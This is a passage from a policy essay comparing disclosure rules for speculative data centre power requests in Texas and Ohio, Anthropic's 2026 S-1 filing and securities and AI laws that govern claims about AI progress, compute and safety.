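Texas had already passed a law aimed at speculative requests. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, covers new or expanded sites that need more than 75 MW. It told the regulator to write rules under which each developer must:

- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of the connection
- show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site
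- tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one
- make a financial commitment towards the transmission lines, such as a deposit for each megawatt

The disclosure rule targets duplicate requests only within Texas, so a developer doesn't have to mention a matching request in Ohio. The developer can also withhold competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share what it learns only with the regulator and ERCOT.

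The regulator published draft rules in March 2026 and adopted a softer version on 18 September, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) describes the main changes.

| | March draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on contracted demand | $50,000 per MW, non-refundable | None |
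| Initial study fee | Depends on the project's size | $100,000 for everyone |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
| What the developer then gets back from its deposit | 20% | Whatever remains after unpaid bills |

The abandoned charge would have made developers act on their private beliefs about their projects, without anyone having to inspect the evidence. Suppose a grid connection for a 100 MW campus is worth $20 million to a developer if it builds there, and nothing otherwise. Under the draft, the developer would have paid $5 million, so going ahead made sense only if it thought it had at least a 25% chance of building. If the $100,000 study fee were its only cost, a 0.5% chance would be enough.

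A flat fee also does the least to deter the largest requests, because it comes to $1,000 per megawatt for a 100 MW campus but only $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus. The abandoned charge of $50,000 per megawatt would have been small for anyone who really meant to build. Stargate's original plan was to spend $500 billion on 10 GW, or $50 million per megawatt, so the charge would have added 0.1% to the cost.

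Developers had reasons to object, though. In *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a lawyer's summary of the draft, Boldt (2026) described its financial obligations as "substantial", and a non-refundable charge takes money even from a developer who builds as promised. NRG (2025), a power company, had suggested a compromise. A developer would deposit, for example, $10,000 per megawatt and get it all back after three years of operation. It would lose the deposit if it withdrew after signing an agreement and being included in ERCOT's plans. This would cost an honest developer little more than the use of its money for a few years. Under the final Texas rule, a developer can fall two years behind schedule and still recover most of its deposit.

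### Ohio's twelve-year commitment

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, received so many requests for power that it had a moratorium on new data centres until the summer of 2025. Fifty customers wanted 30 GW in total, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In July 2025 the state regulator ordered the company to introduce a special tariff (a set of prices and terms) for data centres.

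The tariff applies to new data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more. The law firm Vorys explains that customers must pay each month for up to 85% of the capacity they contracted for, even if they use less, compared with a previous maximum of 65%. A campus that contracts for 200 MW and uses 80 MW could therefore pay for 170 MW. The customer may take up to four years to build up to full demand and must then stay for at least eight more, or pay an exit fee. Customers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must also provide more collateral.

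Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, as reported, but that was only the first drop. The later figures come from a letter AEP Ohio sent the regulator in February 2026, quoted in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| Stage | Capacity | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | 30 GW | 100% |
| Developers asked for a formal study, for a fee | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | 43% |
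| Developers signed contracts | 5.6 GW | 19% |

Even 5.6 GW is a lot for a company whose Ohio customers' peak demand has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years.

### Where 24 gigawatts went

AEP Ohio attributes the fall to speculative projects dropping out. In a press release quoted in Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), it said that uncertain projects had not signed, "effectively filtering them out". The utility has an interest in saying so, and its figures don't separate developers who never meant to build in Ohio from those who did but found the terms too expensive.

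The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, warns that the tariff may drive data centres to other states. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that produced it. These companies do build data centres, so their opposition suggests that the terms impose costs on serious applicants as well as speculative ones. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) counters that the companies' alternative would have moved more of the cost onto household bills. The office represents residential customers and had signed the settlement.

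As a rough guess based on the Texas discount, data centres would eventually have used 27.6% of the 30 GW requested in Ohio, or 8.3 GW. Signed contracts cover 5.6 GW, so the tariff would have deterred or displaced about 2.7 GW of real demand, or 11% of the fall. But many of the early Ohio requests were probably weaker than Texas projects with a utility officer's letter. If no more than 19% of the original requests were real, the signed contracts could cover all of them. The estimate of lost demand would rise if the customers who signed use much less than they contracted for. Speculation and duplicate requests probably explain most of the drop, but the lost demand could still amount to several large campuses.

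Some projects may also have left because of the moratorium, before the tariff existed. Nobody appears to have published a study tracing the sites that dropped out to see whether the same developers built elsewhere.

In February 2026 the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argued that AEP Ohio's reduced forecast of 13 GW was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The association said the inflated forecast would raise what customers pay to secure enough generating capacity, and objected that AEP Ohio was using the 85% minimum payment to treat speculative requests as guaranteed demand.

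That may explain the 3.3 GW. In an earlier submission to PJM, the regional grid operator, AEP had counted only 60% of certain requests, to match the minimum payment at the time. Moving from 60% to 85% of 13 GW adds almost exactly 3.3 GW. If AEP calculated its forecast this way, the manufacturers had a good point, because a minimum payment guarantees the utility's income, but a customer who pays for 85 MW may use only 40 MW. The dispute over AEP's demand figures has gone to the state's highest court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

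### A signature, a track record and a deposit

A utility officer's letter provides much less assurance than a qualified person's signature on a mining estimate, though the two look similar. The qualified person has to explain how they verified the data and can lose a licence for careless work. The utility officer vouches for another company's plans, and ERCOT had to accept the letter as reasonable. Utilities may also benefit from a high forecast, because they generally earn a return on the lines they build.

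Mining codes have never required anyone to calculate a figure like ERCOT's 55.4%, the share of capacity with a particular label that arrived on time. The reconciliation rule in Australia's draft code would only require each company to explain its own differences. But ERCOT applied the same discount to every utility, regardless of how careful each had been. A utility that wanted planners to allow for 100 MW of data centres could submit letters for 362 MW. Separate rates for each utility would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate, because a utility that did so this year would face a bigger discount later.

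Mining codes have nothing like Ohio's exit fees. A mining company pays for its drilling and technical report, but the code doesn't make it forfeit money if the estimate proves wrong. Financial commitments work well against developers who are hedging, because those developers already know they may not build. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes the new tariffs as the strongest tool available for protecting utilities and their customers from the cost of failed projects.

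However, money at risk shows only that a company believes its claim, and the belief can be wrong. Rubicon spent far more on the Phoenix mine than any speculator would have, and the gold still wasn't where its geologists expected. A data centre developer can sign a twelve-year contract in good faith and then fail to get chips or finance. Deposits also favour large technology companies, which can afford to hold several options they may never use, while a smaller developer with a sound project may be unable to find the collateral.

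Investors could learn a good deal from these commitments if companies disclosed them. A company that announced plans for a gigawatt could say how much of it was under contract and what it would owe if it withdrew. The Texas law does not help investors much, because customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities to check compliance is confidential.

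## Anthropic's stock-market filing and the law on AI claims

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time has to disclose far more than a data centre developer tells a Texas utility. It must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business, accounts and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and published amendments on 2, 10 and 17 November. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November and closed the sale two days later at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the sale was worth about $93.5 billion.

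### A threshold met by forecast

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The wording had changed quickly across the first three versions, which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days after that, it reported that it had met the threshold.

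The policy defines the acceleration as two years' worth of progress in one. The baseline is what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or chips alone would not count. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. (A single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold too, but the company doesn't think it is close to having one.)

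The policy applies once Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense for a warning, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waited for the scores would add its precautions late.

Observed acceleration is somewhat like an indicated resource, and expected acceleration is more like an inferred one. Unlike inferred ounces, the weaker evidence should count here, because it triggers precautions. A code could still require Anthropic to label the claim "expected" and to give a range and the basis for it, as Canadian miners must for an exploration target. Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Without a range and a date, nobody can check later whether the expectation was right. Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts for future models were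 also among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment.

The label would also have prevented some confusion. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the amendment. In it, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's trend, but anyone who read only one of them would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

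### Nine hundred billion dollars of computing

Anthropic also disclosed its spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total in the second amendment was $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown of the slightly lower total from a week earlier. Some of the agreements depended on conditions not yet met or gave a party the right to terminate.

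| Commitments disclosed on 2 November 2026 | Due within 12 months of 30 September | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional or terminable | $4.3 billion | $209.5 billion | $213.8 billion |
| All others | $65.5 billion | $616.1 billion | $681.6 billion |
| Total | $69.8 billion | $825.6 billion | $895.4 billion |

The conditional share is 6% in the first year and 25% after that. Suppliers have to raise the money, secure the sites and get regulatory approval, and the contract may end if they fail. Anthropic has in effect disclosed what mining codes call modifying factors and separated the amounts that depend on them, though no rule on AI claims required it to.

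Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. Anthropic left out of that total the $150 billion to $175 billion it expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price. A journalist could therefore truthfully put $276 billion, $682 billion, $895 billion or more than $1 trillion in a headline.

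These figures don't show how much computing Anthropic will have, because the price of computing varies too much. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. To know how many gigawatts will be running in 2028, an investor would need a different table that lists sites and dates.

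Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. US oil companies follow a similar standard when they estimate proved reserves by probability, because they must have at least a 90% chance of producing at least the amount they report. But an oil company's estimate must meet a legal definition, while Anthropic chose its own percentile and hasn't published the forecasts behind it.

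### Who answers for the prospectus

The SEC doesn't vouch for any of these statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Investors enforce much of the law themselves. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or omitted one that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

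Investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, every director and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), of which Anthropic had 22. The company itself has almost no defence if the statement was false. The others can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. This defence resembles the "reasonable diligence" that got Felderhof acquitted after Bre-X.

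Section 11 also lets buyers sue any accountant, engineer or other professional who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of a US registration statement, though only over that part. A mining expert whose estimate appears in the statement can be liable in this way. This expert role is the closest equivalent in general securities law to the qualified person.

No comparable expert has to certify a statement about the speed of AI research. METR wrote the fullest outside assessment of the subject, but an evaluator is liable as an expert under Section 11 only if it agrees to be named as one in the registration statement. Anthropic's officers and directors therefore answer for the passage on the threshold just as they do for the description of the company's share classes. This gives them a strong reason to have a lawyer check the passage, but it is harder for an outsider to tell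 whether anyone with the right technical knowledge checked it.

The remedy is also narrow. Buyers can recover at most their loss relative to the offering price, so they have little to recover while the shares trade above $83. They must sue within three years of the offering. People who own no shares cannot recover anything under Section 11, even if a wrong claim about safety injures them.

### Praise, forecasts and lies

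Outside share offerings, the main law that applies is the general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. Under its main provision, Rule 10b-5, an investor has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Courts usually excuse vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*. "Our most helpful model yet" is too vague for anyone to prove false. A claim like "Our model solves 80% of these problems" can be proved false, and it can mislead even when it is true if the company leaves out the number of attempts. AI developers that want to avoid lawsuits therefore have an incentive to be vague, whereas a mining code requires mining companies to be specific.

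Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove the company knew it was false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't use it for forecasts in its S-1 but could generally use it for the same forecasts in next year's annual report.

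That doesn't make Anthropic liable for every forecast that turns out wrong. Courts may still find that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves mistaken. But the opinion can be misleading if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. A company would risk liability if it said it expected research to double in speed while its internal forecasts contradicted that.

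The authorities have mostly pursued much cruder claims. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in its first cases of *AI washing*, or exaggerating one's use of AI. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had built no such system, but kept making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

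In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the private company Nate, of misleading investors about its use of AI. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the company, whose app was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases. According to the charges, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

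Shareholders are also suing over misleading statements about AI. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, cite a count of 7 such class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote that autumn. They call the rise nearly exponential, but three numbers, one of them for an unfinished year, are weak evidence for that. They also cite a tracker of American AI lawsuits of all kinds, which listed 92.

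### What fraud law leaves undefined

The AI that Delphia advertised did not exist, and neither did Nate's, if the charges are right. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 is a harder case. The score was probably genuine, but nobody could buy the system that achieved it. An investor who called the announcement misleading would have to argue about what "o3" meant, whether the computing cost was material and what OpenAI knew at the time. A court might take years to decide, and its ruling would cover only that announcement.

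Shell's overstatement was easier to measure and punish because the SEC could compare each booking with a legal definition of "proved". AI terms such as "solves", "safe" and "planned capacity" have no such definition, so each case has to start from the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraud cases also come late. Delphia made its claims for about four years before the settlement, and a leading AI developer may release a dozen models in that time.

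### The SEC proposal

Strauss and colleagues want public companies to cover AI in the reports they already file. They collected 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events within four business days. The companies rarely mentioned safety in these filings. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, a small language model classed 67% as positive in tone, 18% as negative and 15% as neutral.

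This is suggestive, but it can't show that companies hid bad news. Many of the events companies report on the form, such as a new contract, are naturally good news, and nobody knows how many AI failures there were to report. The largest technology companies also made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

They base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report serious breaches quickly and describe each year how they manage the risk. They make five recommendations.

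- The SEC would publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material.
- Form 8-K would get its own item for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on.
- Annual reports would include a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it and which suppliers it relies on.
- The SEC would keep prosecuting AI washing.
- Congress would undo parts of a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, that let large companies stay private.

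The last item matters most for AI developers. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting publicly. The JOBS Act raised this threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. An investment vehicle with many people behind it can count as one shareholder. The proposal would count those people individually, and would require a company to report once it had raised a set amount privately, perhaps $1 billion in total. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 alone. Under such a rule, it would have been publishing its accounts for years before it listed.

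The proposal would do less for the claims themselves, because it contains no confidence categories and no accountable expert. Strauss and colleagues also deliberately tie reporting to effects on the business instead of to what a model can do. An outage that costs a bank a week's income would qualify, but a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon might not, unless it threatened the AI company's sales or legal position.

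They also expect markets to discipline companies that manage AI badly by making it more expensive for them to raise money. Outside shareholders would have less power to do this at Anthropic than at most companies because they can't outvote the founders, though they can still sell their shares. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a separate trust can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

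### California, New York and the European Union

Laws written for AI also apply to private developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to resemble SB 53, apply mainly to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

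| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports where needed; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
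| Outside review | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Not required | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Personal sign-off by an expert | No | No | No, though managers must have defined responsibilities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

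The EU code allows wide exceptions to outside review. A developer can skip the review if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter a good deal. Illinois is stricter on this point because it requires annual audits.

Two provisions of SB 53 resemble rules in mining regulation. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It applies even if no investor has lost money. The second lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

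The American penalties are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the EU can fine it 3% of a year's turnover, which at that rate would be about $2 billion. By early December 2026, California's attorney general had been able to enforce the state's law for only eleven months and the European Commission the EU's for only four, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

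### Where a reserve-style code could attach

Stock exchanges could adopt a code fastest. Nasdaq could write one into its listing rules, as Australia's exchange did for mineral reserves, and it would bind Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. But Nasdaq competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings and would be reluctant to act alone. The SEC would also have to approve the rule, which would not cover developers that stay private or list only abroad.

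The SEC could write the rule itself. Its rules for mines and for oil and gas already cover foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. This route suits compute claims best because investors plainly care about them, the sums are large, and Anthropic's split between conditional and other commitments shows that a company can report them by category. The SEC could start by requiring every listed developer to give the same split for each site, in gigawatts as well as dollars, with opening dates and a comparison with the previous year's figures.

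Securities law is poorly suited to safety claims. A dangerous ability in one model might be immaterial to the shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet, even if it could matter greatly to everyone else. Disclosure rules would again not cover privately owned companies, though the general ban on fraud would. At the start of 2026, the SEC was also looking for ways to trim its disclosure rules, so it may be hard to persuade it to add new ones for AI.

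AI statutes are the better place for those claims. California's SB 53 already requires a report with each new model and bans misleading statements in this area. It would have to add the grades, a named person who signs for them and a penalty big enough to matter to a large developer. But the law now doesn't cover data centre plans, and it covers test scores only where they bear on catastrophic risk. A developer could still advertise a mathematics score obtained with computing that no customer can buy, and only general consumer-protection and fraud law would apply. Most of SB 53's duties also don't apply to developers below a revenue threshold, even though they can make major claims too.

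Foreign developers are hard to regulate by any route. The EU's law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and California could try something similar. But either law would be hard to enforce against a company with no local staff or assets, particularly if it releases a model for anyone to download.

No single route covers all three kinds of claim, so a code would probably have to be written into several sets of rules. These would need shared definitions, as the national mining codes have. If the SEC and a state defined "contracted" capacity differently, a developer could go back to quoting whichever total looked better.
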